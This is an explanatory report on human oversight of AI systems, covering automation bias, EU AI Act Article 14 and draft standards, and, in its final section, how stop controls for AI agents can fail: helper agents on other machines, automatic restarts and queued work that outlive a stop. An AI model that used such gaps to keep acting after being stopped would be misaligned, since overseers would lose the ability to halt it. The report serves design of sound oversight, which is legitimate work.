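# Human oversight requirements for AI systems and how their effectiveness is assessed across user configurations

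## What human oversight means and how people fail at it

Human oversight of an AI system means having people watch what the system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and software companies rely on it, and the law requires it for some systems, most prominently under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The overseer is the person who watches the system. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

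Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or less severe. By that measure, a person at a screen with an override button may contribute nothing. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, repeats four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the authority to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role.

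In a welfare office, an AI system might process each benefit claim with its attached documents and recommend paying, reducing or refusing it. A caseworker reviews the recommendations. For her, "intentions that fit the role" means that she cares whether the claimant gets the right decision, and that her managers let her.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Someone who "reviews" an AI system's decisions could be doing one of several jobs. If no disability claim gets a decision until the reviewer clicks a button, she is in the loop. If the system issues decisions by itself while she watches and can halt or reverse one, she is on the loop. Neither job includes deciding whether the office should use the system for disability claims, or at all. The person who decides that, in most offices a director, is in command.

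Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the real difference between a person "in the loop" and a person "on the loop" is causal. When a person is in the loop, the process yields no decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process produces decisions by default, and she can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux point to an older scale of automation levels on which the computer acts at level five if the human approves, and at level six gives the human a limited time to veto. The two levels are adjacent, but the difference matters to people whose claims are handled by a caseworker. If she goes to lunch, their claims wait for her at level five, while at level six the decisions go out.

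The phrase "human in the loop" describes where a person stands in the process, not whether she reads the file. A caseworker who must sign off on each decision is in the loop even if she signs routinely. For this reason, Baum and Laux classify oversight in the legal sense as a demanding form of being on the loop, one that requires the preparedness and capacity to intervene effectively. Common usage instead treats approval of each action as the strictest control available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the common usage and ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, but adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. The two positions are close, since required approval guarantees that a person acts but not that she exercises judgement. The caseworker is often both a step in the decision and the supposed check on it, and Baum and Laux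 want designers to treat this double role as a problem to solve.

Human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene, is cheaper than having someone approve every decision, but it depends on that person staying alert. Someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results can oversee many more decisions, but discovers harm to an individual late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining these arrangements according to the stakes. An office might let the system issue small routine awards under monitoring, but require human approval for any decision above a set sum or for any claimant it regards as vulnerable.

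### Automation bias

Suppose the caseworker does approve every decision. The best-documented way for her to fail is automation bias, the tendency to follow or over-rely on a system's output. It can cause two kinds of error. She makes a commission error when she acts on a wrong output. For example, the system recommends refusing a claim because it has counted a one-off back payment as monthly income, and she refuses it even though a bank statement in the file shows the mistake. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a claimant forgets to list a child who would raise the award, the system does not flag this, and she misses it even though the birth certificate is in the file.

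*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and participants who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one participant never followed them.

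These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They also did better overall than the group without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A manager who looked only at total accuracy would keep the aid, perhaps rightly, but would never find out that the students had come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing was wrong.

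The rates for students using a joystick should not be applied to caseworkers, but the same pattern does appear among professionals. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied, while a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

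Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the caseworker never opens the bank statement; in the strong form, she opens it, sees the discrepancy and still defers to the system. A reminder to check the documents might correct the weak form but would do little for the strong one. They count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This restriction matters for assigning blame. If the office allows her two minutes per file, the wrong refusals she signs result from a staffing decision, and training her to resist automation bias will not help much.

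EDPS describes two cases of failed human oversight in welfare offices. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides, so an adviser who spotted an error might still be unable to correct it. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

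People can also trust a system too little. After seeing it make a mistake, some start to discount its advice even where it outperforms them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every wrong one, but would be useless as an overseer because they would also reject the correct ones. This is why Gaube and colleagues rank "synergy" above error detection as a goal for oversight. By this they mean that the overseer should intervene on wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, ideally so that person and system together do better than either would separately.

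Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a system less than one should because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, found it where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention, as it does for a caseworker whose phone keeps ringing. Giving overseers fewer tasks would not be a full remedy, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review that found automation bias among people who had only a single task, such as reading medical scans.

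### Bainbridge's ironies

In all these cases, the caseworker could have caught the fault with enough time and motivation. Automation can also take away the ability to catch faults. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of this problem.

Her argument begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hard ones. In the benefits office, the system settles the claim of a single employee with one salary, while the caseworker gets the claim of a self-employed father with shared custody and income in two currencies. She always handled such claims, but they used to arrive among dozens of simple ones, from which she learned the rules.

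Skills decay without use. Bainbridge noted that operators who are out of practice at manual control overcorrect and make the process oscillate. She made a similar point about knowledge, since people quickly recall what they recall often and build working knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Classroom instruction is a poor substitute for this practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A caseworker who joined the office after the system arrived may never have calculated an award from scratch.

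In the shorter term, people who have only been monitoring a process also lose track of its current state, and they perform worse on taking over than if they had been in control all along. Later researchers named this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge had noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has had no time to do this and must act on minimal information. The caseworker faces this problem when the system has exchanged letters with a claimant for six weeks and then passes her the file with an appeal deadline the next day.

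Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so the operator cannot simply watch more carefully. An alarm has to monitor the source instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the office installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no independent standard to check it against and can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

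The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and some of its points apply more widely than others. The half-hour limit concerns displays where almost nothing happens. It applies to a caseworker who watches a dashboard of automatic decisions, and much less to one who has to open and decide every file. The point about lost practice does not depend on the display.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't possible. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the largest investment in training, which is awkward for anyone who buys automation to save on staff.

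Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask the user for permission along the way. Users approve so many of these requests that they stop paying attention to them, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to match what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that extended use of AI wears down the capacities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and for agents this claim still rests on early studies and developers' self-reports, though older research on automation makes it plausible.

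### Who decides what the caseworker sees

How much a caseworker runs into these problems depends on how the system is set up. A user configuration is the combination of settings under which one person or organisation runs a system, and it has three layers. The provider ships the product with defaults, for example that the recommendation appears above the evidence. The deployer's administrators then adjust it for the whole office by setting which types of claim the system handles, who may override it, and which decisions need approval. Where they allow it, the caseworker may sort her queue so that the easy files come first, collapse the panel that shows the documents, mute notifications, or approve files in batches. A provider can also build in a locked limit, a restriction that no user setting can remove, such as a rule that no refusal goes out without a human decision.

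When an AI agent runs on a personal computer, one person may be its user, administrator and overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that a wider range of people will oversee such agents, for less critical tasks than most oversight research has studied.

A single setting, the review threshold, can change the caseworker's job. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 1,000 claims a week and has one caseworker, with 40 hours a week to review them. The system gives each recommendation a confidence score from 0 to 100, and 60 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Claims that score below the threshold go to the caseworker, and the office automatically follows the recommendations on the rest. The example assumes that she rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations she sees.

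| Review threshold | Claims she sees | Wrong recommendations among them | Minutes per claim | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 24 | 36 |
| 90 | 300 | 45 | 8 | 24 |
| None (she reviews every claim) | 1,000 | 60 | 2.4 | 12 |

An administrator who wants to clear a backlog lowers the threshold from 90 to 70. This removes 200 claims a week from the caseworker's queue, including 15 with wrong recommendations. Her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, is still 80% on the files that reach her, but across all the office's claims it has fallen from 60% to 40%. She is working the same way as before, and all she can see is a shorter queue. Another 15 errors, which the system makes with high confidence, score above 90 and never reach her at either setting.

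The bottom row looks best only because the table assumes she performs equally well in every row. With under two and a half minutes per file and about one wrong recommendation in seventeen, she would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. If her detection rate fell to 30%, 42 wrong decisions would go out, more than under either threshold.

The administrator has exercised what Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" control, which shapes in advance what the system may do without human approval. They count this as human control as long as someone can inspect the results and revise the setting. Here, someone would need to check a sample of the automatic decisions, because errors in those decisions never reach the caseworker's queue. Relying on the threshold also means assuming that difficult claims get low scores. The EDPS lists a similar belief, that systems will hand unusual cases to a human,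 among flawed assumptions about oversight, because automated systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence.

An evaluator who tested this caseworker with the threshold at 90 would therefore know rather little about oversight in the same office at 70. Evidence about oversight has to show whether the person can notice a fault and act on it in time, and whether both remain true when the settings change.

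## What laws and draft standards require

The caseworker's system helps a public authority decide who receives benefits, so it is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's human oversight duty will apply to it from 2 December 2027. The original date was August 2026, but EU legislators postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date for all the uses in Annex III, which also include credit scoring, education and asylum. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028.

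*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the Omnibus for mainly giving Brussels more time and leaving an overdemanding law in place. At least on human oversight, the law did stay the same. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, shows no amendment.

Not every system in these fields is high-risk. A provider can judge for itself that its system poses no significant risk of harm. One ground is that the system only looks for unusual patterns in assessments that people have already completed, and is not meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. A provider might argue this for a tool that compares the caseworker's finished decisions with earlier ones and marks the outliers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a gap here, because the caseworker may start changing every decision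 that the tool marks, whatever its provider intended, and no authority checks the provider's judgement before the tool goes on sale. Article 14 would not apply to the tool, since it would not be high-risk.

The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who lets an AI agent sort their own tax papers therefore has no oversight duties, however they set up the agent.

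### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article does not define "effectively", and much of the argument about the article is over what that word means.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. A provider should therefore not offer oversight as a substitute for a sound system. The paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the provider gives the caseworker a button that approves fifty files at once, it should foresee that she may use it on files she hasn't read.

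Under paragraph 3, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, for example by blocking a refusal until someone has opened the claimant's documents. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit of 60 files per reviewer per day. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before the system goes on sale, while the office chooses its review threshold afterwards. A limit of 60 files a day works in an office that sends its one caseworker 300 claims a week. If the office then decides that she should review all 1,000, it must either break the limit or let a backlog grow. (The Act deals separately with changes so substantial that a system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements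 before sale.)

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for the overseer.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it sometimes counts a one-off back payment as monthly income |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She knows that after a long run of correct recommendations she tends to stop opening the documents |
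| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a confidence score of 90 means that nine in ten such recommendations are right |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants a claim that the system recommended refusing |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She halts outgoing decisions after a run of wrong refusals, and payments already due still go out |

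Paragraph 4 requires that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It places no duty on the caseworker herself, and it sets no minimum detection rate or time limit for the system to stop. The only numerical requirement in Article 14 is for two people, in paragraph 5.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies only to remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the exception may remove the extra check where a mistake does the most harm.

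An extra check helps most when it is independent. In its 2025 review of human oversight, the EDPS distinguishes sequential checking, in which one person confirms or challenges a colleague's decision, from parallel checking, in which two people decide without knowing each other's decision. The word "separately" in paragraph 5 seems to mean parallel checking. Even then, both reviewers start from the same match and may over-rely on it in the same way.

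### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Some managers in Poland's employment service forbade overrides, so advisers there would have lacked the required authority. According to the German engineering association VDE, the deployer must also follow the system's instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

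Deployers control many of the causes of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the causes identified in the psychological literature include workload, task complexity, training, tiredness, accountability for outcomes, the social environment and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but not how many files a caseworker has to handle. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations, in Article 14. Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources for oversight, and neither article sets a maximum workload.

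Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could close part of this gap by reading the two articles together. They find it plausible that, if the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the training and support the deployer owes them should cover it too. No court can have tested this reading in a dispute over high-risk systems, because the duties do not apply yet.

### The draft standard on human oversight

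Neither article explains how to show that oversight works. The EU leaves that to harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirement the standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

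The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Some older documents cite prEN 18229-1 instead, because the drafters originally planned one text for logging, transparency and human oversight. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists a separate part for each. Public comment on the oversight draft closed in Germany on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The outcome does not appear to be public yet. On 21 October, the European Parliament briefing still listed every requested standard except the one on quality management as under development.

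Comments from the enquiry may not affect the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and they skip the formal vote, they will address comments in the next version. They did not say which drafts this covers. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in how the standards organisations work.

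The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the benefits office, a supervisor might check a sample of last week's decisions, the system might alert the caseworker to an unusual claim, or the caseworker might watch the decisions as they go out. The table of contents doesn't show how demanding the draft is.

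All of these methods have known weaknesses. Retrospective review finds harm only after it has happened, and the EDPS adds that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never get a correction. Alerts work only if the system can identify its own difficult cases. Continuous monitoring is hard to sustain because, according to Bainbridge, people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happens. None of the three category titles refers to a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. The chapter on remote biometric identification comes closest, with a heading on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs".

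Other headings, in the part on risk management, cover a "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". It is uncertain how much these can help an overloaded caseworker. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, states in its scope that the draft is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

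The draft has separate headings for automation bias awareness and automation bias testing, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness. The testing clause must be short, because it and the next clause both begin on page 21. By comparison, the chapter on biometric identification runs from page 24 to page 26.

The draft also gives separate headings to disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14(4)(d) lists together. The caseworker might disregard a recommendation by deciding the claim from the documents alone, override it by replacing a refusal with an award, or reverse it by undoing a refusal that had already gone out. An office could buy a system in which overriding takes one click but reversing yesterday's refusal takes a request to the IT department. Moving the system to a safe state also has its own heading.

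### Guidance from Spain and from the EDPS

While the standards are unfinished, providers and deployers can use non-binding guidance. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), explains Article 14 with two examples, an insulin pump and a system that grants aid to families. Under its guidance, the deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the oversight mechanisms for each level. For high-risk uses, however, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In the aid example, an official examines each application and sets the amount. The system records its own proposal and the official's decision, so anyone can later count how often the two differed.

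This advice could backfire in a busy office, where more errors may get through if the caseworker reviews every claim than if she reviews only the least certain ones. An office could check this with the "forced error" mode AESIA proposes, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment. The guide dates from December 2025, and AESIA planned to update it once legislators had approved the Omnibus.

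The 2025 review by the EDPS focuses more on mistaken assumptions about oversight than on legal requirements. It groups them under the technology, the interaction between people and systems, and human behaviour, and illustrates most of them with a case. One such assumption is that a decision is not automated as long as a human supervises it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

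People also assume that overseers have the power to change something. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Another mistaken assumption, in the case of IBM's Watson for Oncology, was that oversight could make up for a weak system. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch unsuitable cancer treatments, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations. The EDPS is also wary of explanations, because a coherent explanation can make a flawed output more convincing.

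The EDPS chose these cases because oversight had failed in them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails. They show that people with a formal right to intervene may almost never use it, in organisations as different as a police force and a hospital.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the review into a self-assessment for EU institutions. It is more concrete than Article 14 on matters the Act leaves to the employer, though it is not a compliance test. Its items include a maximum workload per shift, protection from reprisals for an operator who halts the whole system, and periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system. Under the checklist, institutions should also re-evaluate their oversight procedure whenever they update the system, since a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. The same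 reasoning would apply when an administrator moves the review threshold, although the checklist does not mention changes to settings.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

Human involvement has a different legal function in data protection law. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read this as requiring a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a human on the loop. An organisation could therefore comply with one article but breach the other.

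The EU's Court of Justice considered how much the human has to contribute in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding on loans. A lender could say that its own staff made the decision, while SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as asking whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

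If the recommendation decides the claim in practice, the benefits office may be making automated decisions under the GDPR even though the caseworker could reject any recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that this can happen even when the provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act's Articles 14 and 26. They also point out that the level of human involvement required by the GDPR's Article 22 remains unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made a decision.

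In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not say what else makes involvement meaningful, but it allows ministers to specify cases by regulation.

The rules California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025 are more specific. A business's decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who can overturn a rejection but never opens the application would fail this test. The recruitment system might still comply with Article 14, which concerns whether its provider enabled her to oversee it. California's rule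 comes closer to testing whether a review took place, although a business would still need records to prove it.

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce requirements for human involvement that are similar to the AI Act's but less specific, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

### Criticisms and replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and raises two objections to them. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies offer assurance that someone will catch the errors, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape blame. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm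 at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review before it adopts the system.

The AI Act partly addresses the worry about faulty algorithms, since oversight under Article 14 is meant to deal with risks that persist after other safeguards. The EDPS concludes in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until it is fixed. Neither point answers the objection that people lack the necessary abilities. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but it does not expressly require the provider to test overseers.

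A more direct reply is that overseers' performance depends on conditions that organisations can change. The EDPS suggests that operators record their own judgement before they see the system's, so that the recommendation cannot influence that first judgement. It also takes up Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or wrong. Organisations would rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of their oversight. This is close to what Green wants, and it means accepting his main point that appointing a person is not itself a safeguard.

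Article 14(4)(b) is, to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They criticize it for requiring only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of that bias. A provider could show a caseworker a warning about it every morning, and she could go on deferring to the system as before. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice requirement.

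They reject this narrow reading. Since paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, they argue, a measure to raise awareness has to achieve something, and nobody can know whether it does without assessing the result. They also acknowledge a reason for the cautious wording. Researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and how to correct it, so a duty to eliminate it might require something no provider knows how to do.

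Such a duty could also do harm. The Act does not mention the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, so a provider who fears a fine has an incentive to design the system so that overseers reject too much. This would harm the deployer and any claimants whose correct awards the caseworker rejected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted this risk because it considered human mistakes more tolerable than letting a machine take over the decision.

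Enforcement is harder because awareness is a state of mind. If a claimant proves that the caseworker signed a wrong refusal, the caseworker may have over-relied on the system, misread a document or followed a bad rule. One decision will rarely show which, and re-creating the conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only viable option. An expert could examine what the office told its overseers about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions, where forty refusals approved in ten minutes would suggest over-reliance.

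People will sometimes disagree about whether the output was wrong. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a recruitment system treats selection as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. An employer then invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's limit, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistical thresholds. An assessor who cannot establish whether the selection was unfair cannot establish whether the recruiter showed automation bias in accepting it.

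Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the duty changes as the research does. They think testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. The heading on testing in prEN 18229-3 suggests that the drafters have at least taken up the idea of testing. A test with deliberate errors would avoid part of the difficulty of proving automation bias, because the tester knows in advance which outputs are wrong. But the result would hold only for the workload and settings used in the test, and the deployer can change both.

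## How a stop control works and how it is tested

The caseworker needs a stop control, a button or procedure that interrupts a running system, to halt a series of wrong refusals. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state but does not define the term. Engineers generally use it to mean that the halted system causes no further harm. Ending a program may take a single command, so most of the work of building a stop control goes into making the halt safe.

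### Halted but not safe

Suppose the benefits office lets an AI agent handle changes of circumstances by itself. A claimant moves in with his partner, so the agent has to close his old award, open a joint one and send a letter explaining the change. If someone ends the agent's process after the first step, the claimant has no award and hasn't been told.

A database can prevent half-finished work by grouping changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops halfway through, the database restores the old award. But a transaction covers only changes inside the database, so it cannot recall a bank payment or a posted letter. For those steps, the designers need a separate action that makes up for the original, such as sending a corrected letter, and someone has to make sure that this action still runs after the stop.

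Stopping an agent does not stop work it has already passed to other systems. If it put 200 payment changes into a file at noon and the bank collects the file at six, stopping the agent at one o'clock leaves the changes in the file. The agent may also have started helper agents on other machines, and these can keep running. The original agent may restart too, because data centres often run software that restarts any program that ends. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across servers, does this by default. Automatic restarts make services more reliable, but a new copy of the agent can be running seconds after the caseworker thinks she has stopped it.

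Switching everything off would deal with the copies but could do more harm than the fault. If the same system pays existing awards, people will miss their rent. A safe state for this office might mean that existing awards continue at the last approved amount, no refusal or reduction goes out, and new claims go to caseworkers. This requires some components to keep running and caseworkers to be able to decide claims without the system, a skill Bainbridge expected automation to erode. The state is also safe only for a while, because an office with one caseworker can hold new claims for a day or two before the backlog starts to hurt claimants.

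### What carries over from machines

Factories have dealt with a similar problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. These categories translate fairly well to software, although the standard covers only machinery.

| Stop category | On a machine | Equivalent for an AI agent | Weakness for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
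| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the process and withdraw its access at once | Leaves work half-finished |
| 1 | Brake under power, then cut the power | Let the agent finish or undo its current step, then end it and withdraw its access | Takes longer and relies on the agent to work properly until it ends |
| 2 | Brake under power and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its access intact | The agent can start acting again |

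ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. Both end with the power cut, because a machine that still has power can move again. By the same reasoning, a pause button that leaves an agent with its passwords is a poor emergency stop, though it is useful to a caseworker who wants to look something up.

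Braking can stop a machine sooner than cutting its power, because a heavy drum may coast for some time once the power is off. For the agent in the benefits office, a controlled (category 1) stop gives it time to open the joint award before it ends. But someone is pressing the button because the agent is misbehaving, and a controlled stop gives it a little longer to act. Machine builders can limit this risk by braking for a fixed time and then cutting the power, whether or not the machine has stopped. Software engineers do much the same. Kubernetes, for example, signals a program to finish and, by default, forces it to end if it is still running 30 seconds later.

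Several other rules in ISO 13850 make sense for agents. The emergency stop must take priority over every other function in every operating mode. Resetting it must not restart the machine, so when an office releases its stop control, the agent should not automatically send the 200 letters in its queue. The designer must also define each button's span of control, which is the parts of the machinery it stops. This is harder for an agent than for a press, whose parts are bolted together. An agent's helpers can run in several data centres and act through other companies' services, so somebody has to keep an up-to-date list of what the control covers.

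ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protection, not a replacement for them, partly because a person may not reach the button in time.

### The time budget

A stop prevents a particular harm only if

detection time + decision time + halting time < time until harm.

Detection time runs from the start of the wrong action to the alert, decision time from the alert to the order to stop, and halting time from the order until the system can no longer act.

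If the alert takes 10 seconds, the caseworker needs 30 seconds to decide, and the system takes 35 seconds to halt, stopping the agent takes 75 seconds in total. An agent that completes a wrong payment in 60 seconds will have sent the money 15 seconds before the system halts. The office therefore needs either the caseworker's approval before the payment starts or a way to get the money back.

Making the stop faster would help only if the office shortened the right step. Even with an instant alert, the stop would take 65 seconds, which is too slow. If the other two steps took as long as they do now, the caseworker would have to decide in under 15 seconds, barely enough time to open the file. An automatic stop that didn't wait for her would work in time, at 45 seconds, but it would also halt payments at every false alarm.

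The office could instead lengthen the time until harm by holding every payment for two minutes before it goes to the bank. Machine designers gain time by adding distance. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, bases the minimum distance between a light curtain and the moving parts on how fast a person can approach and how long the machine takes to stop. If a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second and the machine takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to stand at least 80 centimetres away, plus an allowance for how far the hand gets before the curtain detects it. Just as a slower machine needs a more distant curtain, an office with slower reviewers needs a longer holding period, which makes claimants wait longer.

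An office should estimate decision time using the slowest response it wants to be protected against, rather than an average. If 30 seconds is the caseworker's average, she will often take longer, and she may take five minutes if she is on the phone. An office that plans with averages will miss the deadline in many of the cases it planned for.

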